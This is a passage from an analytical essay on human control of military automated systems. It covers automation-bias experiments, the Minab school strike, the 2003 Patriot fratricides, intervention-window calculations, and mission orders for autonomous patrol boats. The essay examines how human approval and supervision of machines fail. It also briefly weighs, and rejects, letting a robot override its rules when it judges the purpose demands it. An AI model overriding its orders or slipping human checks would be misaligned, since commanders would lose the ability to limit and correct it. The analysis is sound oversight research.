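*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment in a military setting. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using features such as wing shape. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. After giving an answer, they received, in most rounds, a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the survey described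 as extensively tested or as still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and respondents could then keep or change their answer.

They changed it in 23% of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of switching after advice from an AI was 20% among people who knew least about AI, 25% among those with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that a little knowledge makes people confident in AI before they have learned its limits.

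However, the experiment shows who follows a machine's advice, but much less about who follows it when they shouldn't. A person who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. The respondents also had good reason to want help, since on average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and guessing would have produced 2.5.

Kahn and colleagues came closer to that question in May 2025, when they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. This time they took into account whether the advice was right, and used only the easier rounds, in which respondents could work out the answer from what they saw. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, against 18.2% for the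 comparison group. These switches to a wrong answer made up 3.9% and 9.0% of all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong.

This is encouraging for armies, but training may not explain the gap between the cadets and the public. The cadets were better at the task from the start, answering 77% of practice questions correctly compared with the public's 52%, and the public had taken the survey three years earlier. The gap remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores and AI background, but the adjustment cannot correct for every difference between people who choose a military academy and the public.

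Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected *correct* advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make stubbornness a bigger problem than gullibility. This figure is doubtful because it seems to include cadets who already had the right answer and received advice that agreed with it, so they had nothing to change. It is based on 516 cadet rounds, which is close to the expected total of about 524 easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 easier rounds × 4/9 with advice).

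Both experiments probably make approval look safer than it is. Respondents gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, whereas the officer on the strait sees "hostile" before looking at the picture. Neither experiment tested what people miss when the machine raises no alarm. The advice was also wrong about half the time, but a navy would buy software that is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

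Operators can also cause deaths by rejecting correct information from a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement. A rule requiring officers to distrust the machine would not have saved the passengers.

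### The hearing in Washington and the school in Minab

The US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports the testimony of Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, who said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." In her view, the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information or time to challenge a recommendation but remains formally responsible for the strike. She cited Ukraine, where AI has cut some decisions from hours to minutes. She identifies the right things to check but does not measure how often approval fails.

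Many people had the Minab strike in mind. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before, so critics quickly suspected that software had picked the school.

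*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), the first detailed account, attributed the strike to human error rather than AI. Former officials and people familiar with the campaign said that the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that the United States had compiled over decades, and that the military was using AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets. Human analysts had missed changes in satellite images, or had failed to enter public information about the school in the targeting database. Reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the last day or two before the strike, but without older pictures for comparison they had little reason to doubt the record.

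Later accounts of the Pentagon's investigation described a larger role for AI. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) cites a September Bloomberg report in which officials blamed outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen because the military's systems did not share information.

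The detail most relevant to automation bias comes from a partisan newsletter that also draws on Bloomberg. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

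The investigation was still unpublished in October, and Pentagon staff had reportedly heard that it would not be released until after the November elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The evidence is therefore second-hand and supports only a limited conclusion. People had recorded the site wrongly long before the war, and no public account shows that software chose the school or mislabelled it. If the officials are right, AI helped speed up the process, and some staff relied on it for a check it was not making. That would be a kind of error that the West Point experiment could not test, in which nobody acts because the system gives no warning.

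### What a real check requires

None of this means that approval is always a formality. Defenders of approval can reply that it works when the person has enough time, information from outside the machine, and the freedom to refuse. Hobbs and Li advise using approval for separate decisions with long gaps between them, which assumes the first condition. The Minab case suggests that time alone is not enough, since people had years to correct the wrong record.

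Independent information may matter most in a second check. Suppose two checks each miss one error in ten. If they use different evidence and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss only one error in a hundred. But if both rely on the same database and the error is in that database, the second check may add nothing. The number of people who approved a target is therefore a poor measure of how well they checked it.

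AI could also do the second check. Albergotti argues that a closer look at the satellite images, or even an internet search, could have prevented the disaster, and that AI can process far more of this material than human reviewers can. Central Command seems to agree. After the strike, it tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This could help if the software looks for evidence against striking a target in sources the first analysts did not use, but it could make matters worse if reviewers take the absence of a warning as proof that a target is safe to strike.

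Freedom to refuse is harder to observe. An officer on the strait may be formally free to reject proposals, but if her commander counts approvals per hour, or she has to write a report only when she rejects one, she will learn to approve them. A navy could test for this by inserting false proposals into exercises and recording how many she rejects. It should also include proposals that respond to genuine threats, because otherwise an officer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

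Even a well-informed officer who is free to refuse needs time to decide. She has six minutes to decide about the unknown vessel at two miles, and if she does nothing, the gun does not fire and the fishing crew are unharmed. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the same distance in about 12 seconds. A ship whose defences need approval for each shot may be destroyed before she can open the evidence, so navies let some defensive weapons fire unless a person stops them.

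## Human-supervised systems: the machine acts unless stopped

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, lets its crew choose between a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory and by 2017 had more than 35 years' experience of such systems.

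An operator who doesn't stop a shot may agree with the computer, but she may also still be reading the screen, be out of the room or have a broken headset. A supervised shot is therefore no evidence that anyone agreed to it, whereas an approved shot shows at least that somebody pressed a button. The risk of responding slowly also differs, because in semi-automatic mode an enemy missile may get through, while in automatic mode the battery may shoot down a friendly aircraft.

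The better default depends on what the system is likely to fire at. Suppose nobody has time to examine a target that the computer has labelled hostile, and the label is right with probability *p*. Firing does less harm on average if *p* times the harm of letting an attacker through exceeds (1 − *p*) times the harm of hitting a friend or civilian. If a missile could kill 300 sailors and a mistaken shot would kill a crew of two, firing saves lives on average even if the label is right only one time in 100. If the mistaken shot would hit an airliner with 300 people aboard, the label has to be right more than half the time for firing to save lives.

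### From radar contact to launch

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 air-defence systems and describes how they typically work. A search radar detects an object, and a computer calculates its speed and course and compares them with the zones in which the battery may fire. These zones take account of the flight paths of airliners and friendly military aircraft. Some systems also use identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends the object a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one may mean only that the transponder is broken or that the battery doesn't have the right codes.

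The software then labels the object, and may well label it "missile" if it is fast, diving towards the battery and not replying to IFF. The operator sees a symbol on a screen, not a picture of the object. If there are several threats, the computer ranks them. In automatic mode, it then launches an interceptor at the top-ranked threat.

The operator can halt the engagement before launch, and on Patriot she can also abort the interceptor in flight. A crew can put the launchers on standby, which prevents any automatic shot until someone makes them ready again. Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode is otherwise mostly all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence how the computer handles an engagement.

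### Fifty-two seconds or seven

The intervention window is the time in which a supervisor can still usefully stop the machine. For an air-defence system, it is roughly:

**window = (detection range − last useful firing range) ÷ closing speed − processing time**

The last useful firing range is the closest a threat can get before the system must fire to hit it in time. Processing time is how long the computer takes to show the operator a label. Suppose a radar detects objects at 30 km, the system must fire by 10 km, and processing takes 15 seconds. The threat travels 20 km between detection and the last useful shot.

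| Closing speed | Time to cover 20 km | Intervention window |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 67 seconds | 52 seconds |
| 600 m/s | 33 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 900 m/s | 22 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 1,350 m/s | 15 seconds | None |

Supervision can work only if the window is longer than the time the operator needs to notice the symbol, understand it, decide and send the command. If these steps take her 5, 12, 5 and 3 seconds, she needs 25 seconds in total. She can then supervise shots at threats flying at up to 500 metres a second, but not at faster ones.

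Better equipment would help, within limits. To give the operator her 25 seconds against a missile flying at 900 metres a second, the radar would have to detect it at 46 km. Because the Earth is curved, a ship's radar 20 metres above the water normally cannot detect a missile 5 metres above the waves until it is about 28 km away, however powerful the radar is. Faster processing is more promising, since the operator gains every second the computer saves. Being able to abort the interceptor in flight would also extend her window from 7 seconds to 12, because an interceptor flying at 1,000 metres a second would meet the missile about 5 seconds after launch.

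The formula also assumes that the system waits until the last useful moment to fire. Crews have a good reason to let it fire earlier, because that leaves time for a second shot if the first misses. But if the system fires as soon as it has labelled the threat, the supervisor has no time to stop the launch and can only try to abort the interceptor.

### How many countries have them

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) lists at least 30 countries that had such systems in use or in development in 2015, ranging from the United States, Russia and China to Chile, Bahrain and New Zealand. The systems include large ones such as Patriot and Aegis, its counterpart on US warships; rapid-firing guns such as the Dutch Goalkeeper; and devices fitted to armoured vehicles to shoot at incoming rockets.

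The number is probably higher now, although later figures count slightly different things. Bode and Watts cite an estimate by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that 89 states operate air-defence systems of some kind, but many of these systems may have no automatic firing mode. Their figure for close-in weapons, the guns and short-range missiles that are a warship's last defence, is a closer match. More than 45 states operate about 2,000 of these. By 2017, the American manufacturer of one model, the Phalanx gun, had built over 850 for more than 20 states. According to CSIS's *Patriot*, 18 countries operate the Patriot system. None of these figures shows how often crews switch on the automatic mode.

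### How Patriot came to fire by itself

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there during a nuclear war would have been an enemy warhead, but Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly. Hawley took part in early studies suggesting that the automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and when the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised against using that mode.

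The 1991 Gulf War changed the Army's mind about automatic operation. Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles came in too fast for operators to manage each engagement by hand, so crews switched to automatic. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came home confident. In 1992, Hawley warned in a paper about over-reliance on automation in air defence, but nobody acted on it. The Army went on to reduce its crews' training and experience.

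### The Tornado, March 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, two British Tornado aircraft were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The second, ZG710, had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the fullest official account. The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. They sent an IFF signal and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between the computer's classification and the destruction of the aircraft.

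The Royal Air Force inquiry found problems with both the Tornado and the Patriot battery. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a failed power supply, and no warning light alerted the aircrew. Patriot's programmers had based its criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles on weapons from all over the world rather than on Iraq's arsenal, which made the criteria so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them. The battery could have used a second IFF code that all coalition aircraft carried, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through another battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture.

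The Army had also trained its crews to react fast, fire early and trust the system. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have relabelled the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting is easier to recommend in hindsight, because a real anti-radiation missile would have destroyed the radar first. The crew had followed their rules of engagement, which the inquiry considered too weak to protect friendly aircraft.

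US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and blamed the transponder for the misidentification, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The transponder is only part of the explanation. In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) examined how the parts of the system interacted and found that the battery relied on a single means of identification, which failed. With the other code or a data link to headquarters, the crew might have discovered the mistake.

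A minute was long enough to stop the shot by the formula's standard, but the crew had no reason to stop it because everything on their screen supported the label. Enough time to intervene is therefore necessary for supervision to work, but not sufficient.

It is also unclear whether this was a failure of supervision or of approval. The Ministry of Defence says the crew launched the missile, which suggests that somebody approved the launch. Hawley, however, attributes both of that year's shootings to reliance on the automatic mode. The difference may have mattered little in practice. Bode and Watts argue that when an air-defence system works at machine speed, a requirement for approval can become a veto with a time limit, because the operator goes along with the computer unless she finds an objection in time.

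### The Hornet, ten days later

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18 Hornets were flying back to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor's seeker found one of the Hornets. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

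Central Command gave a different account, summarised in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the Hornet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each report made the others more convincing, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

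The accounts may describe the same order, since Hawley himself calls the instruction to ready the launchers "tantamount to an order to engage." If Hawley is right, the system could not fire while the launchers were on standby, but once they were ready it could fire unless someone stopped it, and the officer who gave the order did not realise he had made this change. In Central Command's version, people decided to fire, and the agreement between batteries gave them false confidence, as can happen whenever several checks share the same error.

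The investigators also disagreed about blame. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and the board was judging with hindsight. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

### What the Army changed

The US Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units' operations, first took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless it specifically authorised the shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this approval, so in Hawley's view the rule took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, Iraq fired no more of them. The Air Force still held the authority to approve shots when Hawley wrote in 2017.

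The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and asked for more operator involvement, supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted reliable IFF, safe corridors for returning aircraft and better information sharing between air-defence systems. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command reviewed the inquiry's report and added his own recommendations, including an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

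The Army added more oversight of firing decisions, put situations like those of 2003 into its training, and taught operators to question the computer's labels. But Hawley reports that the training did not become much longer, and that crews still moved to other jobs before they were truly proficient. When tests of new software departed from the script, similar mistakes still occurred.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

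The board nevertheless called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas Patriot was defending. Crews engaged all nine, certainly destroying eight and probably destroying the other. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so the two mistaken engagements amount to a low rate of one for every 20,500 sorties. But because real missiles were so rare, those two were 18% of the system's 11 engagements. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, as in the kind of war the system was designed for, and the number of mistakes had stayed the same, the share of engagements against friendly aircraft would have been about 0.2%, even with the same software.

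The 11 engagements also suggest that using the same default for all targets was wrong. Nine of the ten targets that the system labelled as ballistic missiles were ballistic missiles. The only target it labelled as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. These numbers are tiny, but they fit the British inquiry's complaint that the criteria ignored which weapons Iraq actually had. A commander could reasonably have let the system fire at ballistic missiles by itself while requiring firm evidence and a person's approval before it fired at anything labelled as an anti-radiation missile.

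### Is a seven-second veto control?

Supporters of supervised defences argue that without them there would often be no defence. Suppose ten missiles approach a ship together at 300 metres a second. An officer who needs 25 seconds for each can approve only two shots within the 52-second window, and eight missiles get through. In automatic mode, the system can engage as many as its launchers allow. Despite what he saw with Patriot, Hawley thinks this kind of saturation attack clearly requires a high level of automation. He also warns of operators who trust the system too little and hold it back when it should be allowed to act.

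Scharre and Horowitz add that countries have used these weapons very narrowly, to defend bases and vehicles with people in them against missiles, rockets and aircraft rather than to target people. The operators are on site and can physically switch off a malfunctioning system. Scharre and Horowitz concede that an operator may be too late to prevent the first wrong shot, although she can stop the system from continuing. Her override is still worth having because it limits the damage.

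Bode and Watts think this concedes too much. In their view, the operator's part in choosing specific targets has become so small that it is essentially meaningless. They also worry that decades of using air defences this way have made minimal control seem normal without any public debate. Their evidence comes from five well-known disasters, including the two shootings of 2003, so it is good evidence of how supervision fails but cannot show how often.

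Hawley's experience supports much of their complaint. The Pentagon requires "positive human control" of such weapons but has never clearly defined it, and he has seen people treat little more than "a warm body" at the console as enough. He believes an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Even good crews struggle to stay alert for long periods and then quickly work out what is happening when something goes wrong.

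The objection is hard to answer for the fastest threats. The person at the console needs 25 seconds but has only 7, so she does not control the individual shot. Automation protects the ship in the ten-missile attack, but it gives her no more time to think. In 52 seconds she can examine two of the ten tracks, so if one of the ten is a friendly aircraft, she has only about one chance in five of looking at it before the system fires.

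Returning the decision to fire to humans would not remove the danger. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy Super Hornets in the Red Sea after its crew mistook them for Houthi anti-ship missiles. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit, and the second missile missed by one or two aircraft lengths. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that Navy investigators held the commanding officer responsible for his decision to shoot, but also found that the IFF system had failed repeatedly and that the sailors on duty did not know it was down. Calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) also describes a long pattern of rushed training. The faulty identification and isolated crew closely resemble the Tornado case, although here a person decided to fire.

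### Where each belongs

Supervised firing suits places where attacks are fast and may come in large numbers, friendly forces are few or easy to recognise, and the target has a distinctive flight path. Examples are a warship in open sea with no friendly aircraft nearby and a base under mortar fire, since mortar shells fly differently from most aircraft. Requiring an officer's approval before firing suits a crowded sky with occasional threats, as in Iraq in 2003, provided the officer has information beyond the computer's label for the target.

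Conditions can change within a day, so a crew may need both modes. Switching between them adds risk, as the Hornet case shows, so everyone who can give an order has to know which mode is on. It would be safer still if an order to get ready could never cause a launch by itself.

The six patrol boats in the strait have less need of supervised firing. If a boat must fire on the unknown vessel before it comes within half a mile, the operator has about 16 minutes at 20 knots by the same formula, which is ample time for the boat to request her approval. A missile attack would leave her only seconds. But the boats have no crew, so the navy may prefer to lose one because nobody approved a shot in time rather than risk shooting down an airliner.

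The crew of a frigate with 200 people aboard cannot make that choice. If a missile leaves them seven seconds to react, they have to exercise most of their control before the attack, when they choose which criteria to load, in which directions the system may fire and when to switch it on. The Royal Air Force inquiry wanted Patriot's criteria to be based on Iraq's known weapons, and planners could likewise have made that change in advance, weeks before the Tornado took off.

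## Human-instructed systems: orders given in advance

In human-instructed operation, nobody has to be at a console while the machine carries out its mission, so a person controls it almost entirely through the mission order and the decision to send it. A Patriot crew may also choose its criteria before an attack, but it is still at the console when the attack comes.

### From an intention to an order

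Suppose the commander responsible for the strait wants to know about every vessel that crosses it without identifying itself, but does not want a fight. A boat cannot act on those wishes directly, so a planner, usually with software, turns them into tasks, such as patrolling a sector and photographing vessels, and rules limiting how the boats may carry them out. The planner then checks whether the boats have enough fuel and whether any of the rules conflict, and may run the patrol in a simulator. A named person releases the order, and the boats load it and leave.

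At sea, each boat makes its own plans within the order. If a tanker blocks its route, the boat goes around it. If one boat breaks down, the other five may divide its sector among themselves. The boats can change how they do the job, but only a person may change the goal or the limits.

The order for the ten-day patrol might read as follows.

| Part | Instruction |
|---|---|
| **Goal** | Report every vessel that crosses the strait without transmitting an identity |
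| **Area** | Six sectors, one for each boat, all at least three miles from either shore |
| **Duration** | From 06:00 on 1 June to 06:00 on 11 June |
| **Permitted actions** | Choose courses and speeds within the sector; cover the sector of a boat that has broken down; approach an unidentified vessel, photograph it and hail it three times |
| **Prohibitions** | Do not fire; do not come within one mile of a crewed vessel; do not leave the assigned area |
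| **Reports** | Report unidentified vessels, collisions and damage at once; report position, fuel and faults every six hours |
| **Stopping conditions** | Return to harbour when the time is up, when fuel falls to the amount needed for the trip plus 20%, or when the boat can no longer fix its position to within 200 metres |

Some of the commander's meaning is already missing. "No fight" has become "do not fire", although a boat could start a fight without firing, for example by heading for a warship at full speed in the dark. (A planner who is certain about the ban on firing could also leave the ammunition ashore.)

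### A timetable or a playbook

The simplest way to instruct a boat is with a fixed script of movements and times, such as "go to point A, wait 20 minutes, take a photograph, go to point B". Early American trials with groups of robots used instructions that were not much more complex. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) reports that about a dozen autonomous boats performed very simple manoeuvres in the Navy's SWARM event, and that another event, LOCUST, used choreographed manoeuvres.

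A script is easy to test, and the planner knows where each boat should be at three in the morning a week later. A smuggler can work this out too, because a boat that goes up and down a 24-mile line at 8 knots returns to each end every six hours. A day of watching is enough to learn when the far end is empty. The script also contains no goal from which the boat could replan, so the boat turns for point B on schedule even when the unknown vessel approaches.

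Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed a more flexible method in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007). They borrowed the playbook from team sports, in which a coach calls a short name and every player knows the sequence of moves it stands for. An operator on the strait might call "shadow" and add as many details as she likes, such as which boat should go, how far off it should stay and for how long. The software decides the rest, within limits the designers have built into the play.

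Filling in more details takes the operator more work but makes the boat's behaviour easier to predict. A designer who builds in one level of automation fixes that trade-off for every future mission, while a playbook lets the operator choose how much to specify each time she gives an order. She might specify everything near a shipping lane and almost nothing in open water. Anduril's Lattice, which offers a menu of ready-made behaviours and formations, works on a similar principle.

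Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues tested a simple playbook in experiments published in 2005. Participants played a computer game of capture the flag, commanding up to eight simulated robots against a team of the same size. Depending on the condition, they could call automated plays, steer the robots by hand from point to point, or do both. Participants who could do both generally won more often and finished sooner than those limited to one method, presumably because no set of plays suits every opponent.

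However, these participants watched the whole game and could call a new play as soon as the old one went wrong. The experiments therefore support using playbooks when a person is present. A planner who will be absent for ten days has to decide before the boat leaves which play it should use and what should make it switch to another.

### Checking an order like a proof

An order with many such branches is hard to check by reading, so researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School have worked on a way for computers to help. In *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, Brutzman and Blais (2020) set out to give commanders confidence that distant robots "will do what they are told to do" and will not do what their orders forbid.

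Their missions consist of goals, and each goal is linked to the next one for success and the next one for failure. In a sample mission, an underwater vehicle searches area A. If the search succeeds, the vehicle takes measurements there and then searches area B. If it fails, the vehicle goes directly to B. After that it meets another craft in area C and travels to its recovery point. The mission has five goals with two outcomes each, so a reviewer can inspect ten branches one at a time instead of tracing all 18 possible histories from start to finish.

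A computer can check that each branch leads somewhere and that the file follows the rules of the language. The project adds a Mission Execution Ontology to look for contradictions in meaning. This is a formal vocabulary that defines terms such as "goal" and "constraint" and the relations that can hold between them, so that software can query an order and draw logical conclusions from it. In this version, a goal has a third branch, which the robot takes if it would violate a constraint. In a longer report also titled *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) describe how planners write the order in terms that both people and machines can read, test its logic, and run it in simulation, repeating these steps until the order is ready.

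Brutzman and Blais also want an officer to read the mission and be able to say, "yes I understand and approve". They regard a mission that fails this test as badly defined, no matter who carries it out. The sample mission shows why the test is still necessary. If the vehicle reaches area A but fails to take its measurements, it goes straight to the recovery point, skipping the search of B and the meeting in C. That might be sensible, since a failed sensor could make the other tasks pointless, or it might leave another craft waiting for hours. The branch is logically sound in both cases, and only someone who knows the mission's purpose can tell whether it is sensible.

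Brutzman and colleagues applied the method to four naval missions of increasing difficulty, from tracking a sailor who has fallen overboard to fighting off pirates. In the hardest mission, an adversary makes a hospital ship emit a warship's electronic signals. In one version, the robots react directly to the signals and attack the ship, which is a war crime. In the other, they must first compare the signals with other evidence of the ship's identity and have a person authorise lethal force. These robots hold their fire, report the threat and search for whoever is behind the deception.

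Brutzman and colleagues conclude that people can keep control of robots over long distances and periods through well-defined orders and secure communications. The hospital ship is weak evidence for this, at least where firing is concerned, because what saves it is partly a person who must approve the attack. In that mission, the gun is human-controlled and only the rest is human-instructed. Elsewhere Brutzman and Blais allow a supervisor to authorise critical steps towards lethal force in advance, and an officer who had done so would not have been there to notice the trick. (Raytheon, which makes missiles, paid for the longer report and employed one of its three authors.)

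A formal check can establish that an order is consistent, but the boat's sensors still have to identify the objects the order refers to. If the order forbids attacks on hospital ships and the software labels a hospital ship as a destroyer, the robot can sink it without registering a violation. Brutzman and Blais accept that machine learning can help with such labels but hold that statistical methods are unsuitable for following rules of engagement.

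### Orders in plain English

Few officers will learn a special command language, and the Pentagon would prefer not to require one. On 13 January 2026, it offered up to $100 million in prizes for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that would convert a commander's spoken or written words into instructions for a mixed fleet of robots. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), companies compete in increasingly difficult sprints and are eliminated if they fail one.

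Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) quotes guidance to companies that requires the software to work when contact with the robots is intermittent. The software must also show operators realistically what the robots are doing and whether they can be reached, "preventing false assumptions of control." This is hard to do because operators who give a fleet orders in ordinary English may easily feel that the orders are getting through, even when they aren't.

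The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, which relies on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a six-month competition in five phases. The later phases include finding and engaging targets. SpaceX and xAI were reportedly working together on the entire project. OpenAI, which took part through a partner, limited its contribution to functions such as voice control and ruled out operating the swarms, integrating weapons or selecting targets. Several defence officials told Bloomberg that generative AI should only translate commands, not control the drones' behaviour.

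As of 19 November, ten months after the announcement, the Pentagon had named no winners. It said it would publish the results when the challenge was complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). There are therefore no public figures on how often the competing systems misunderstand an order.

The officials' distinction between translating and controlling is hard to maintain, because a translator has to decide what the order means. A sample command in the guidance tells the craft to hold position, save their batteries and "wait for further tasking unless a threat crosses Line Bravo." It does not define a threat or specify what the craft should do if one crosses the line. A sailor would know this from the briefing, but software has to get the answer from somewhere, and Strachan warns in *Team Players* that large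 language models tend to fill gaps with assumptions.

Strachan quotes another of the Pentagon's examples: "Shadow that vessel at twenty kilometers and avoid radar exposure." "Avoid radar exposure" could mean that the boat should keep its own radar off, since the other vessel might detect the transmissions, or that it should stay out of sight of the other vessel's radar. Under the second reading, the order may be impossible to obey, because a radar 20 metres above the water can in principle detect a boat two metres high at about 24 kilometres. The software must then either break one part of the order or request clarification, which it cannot do if the boat is out of contact.

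Combining the methods would help. A language model could draft the order, a formal checker could look for contradictions, and the software could show the operator on a map how it interprets the order before she releases anything. Strachan describes two existing university systems, Word2Wave and OceanChat, that convert ordinary instructions into structured plans for underwater vehicles. These plans are much easier to check than a paragraph of English. Showing the operator the software's interpretation adds perhaps a minute, which hardly matters before a ten-day patrol but might be too long during a battle.

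### Obeying the order and missing the point

The patrol order in the table is fairly careful but would still go wrong. It requires the boats to hail a vessel three times but sets no interval between hails, so a boat that plays its recording three times in ten seconds has complied. It also defines its targets by the absence of a signal, so a smuggler who transmits a ferry's identity can cross the strait every night without appearing in a report.

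The ban on coming within a mile of a crewed vessel, which is meant to prevent collisions and confrontations, causes more trouble. If a trawler heads for a patrol boat at 10 knots, the boat can keep its distance only by retreating at the same speed, and after 90 minutes the trawler has pushed it 15 miles. Anyone with six trawlers could clear the strait of robots this way without using weapons. If the trawler keeps coming when the boat reaches the edge of its sector, the boat can no longer obey both this ban and the rule against leaving the area.

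A simulation might well expose this conflict, and the planner could then decide which rule takes priority. If the boat may leave its area, it can be herded into someone else's waters, but if it must stay, the trawler's crew can board it and take the machine gun.

The orders still do not cover the fishing boat with the burning engine. The planner could add a rule that a robot boat which detects a fire or a distress flare should report it at once, stay close and relay radio calls. This would probably be worth doing, although a smuggler could then draw the robot boat away by setting fire to a barrel of oil. Each new rule covers only a case that somebody has thought of, and twenty yes-or-no facts about an encounter, such as whether it is night or whether the vessel is towing a net, already give more than a million combinations.

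Human subordinates cope with gaps in their orders because they know what the orders are for. Armies that use traditional "mission orders" tell officers the purpose and let them choose the method. Devitt writes in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) that a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster at Goose Green in the Falklands War.

A robot boat with the same freedom could set aside any rule when it determined that the purpose required it. It would then have no firm limits, and its commander could not say beforehand what it would not do. One compromise is to let the robot depart from its order only to do less, by holding back, withdrawing or requesting instructions. This rule works well for the gun but doesn't help the fishing crew, who need the boat to do more than its order allows.

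### Can a commander decide in advance?

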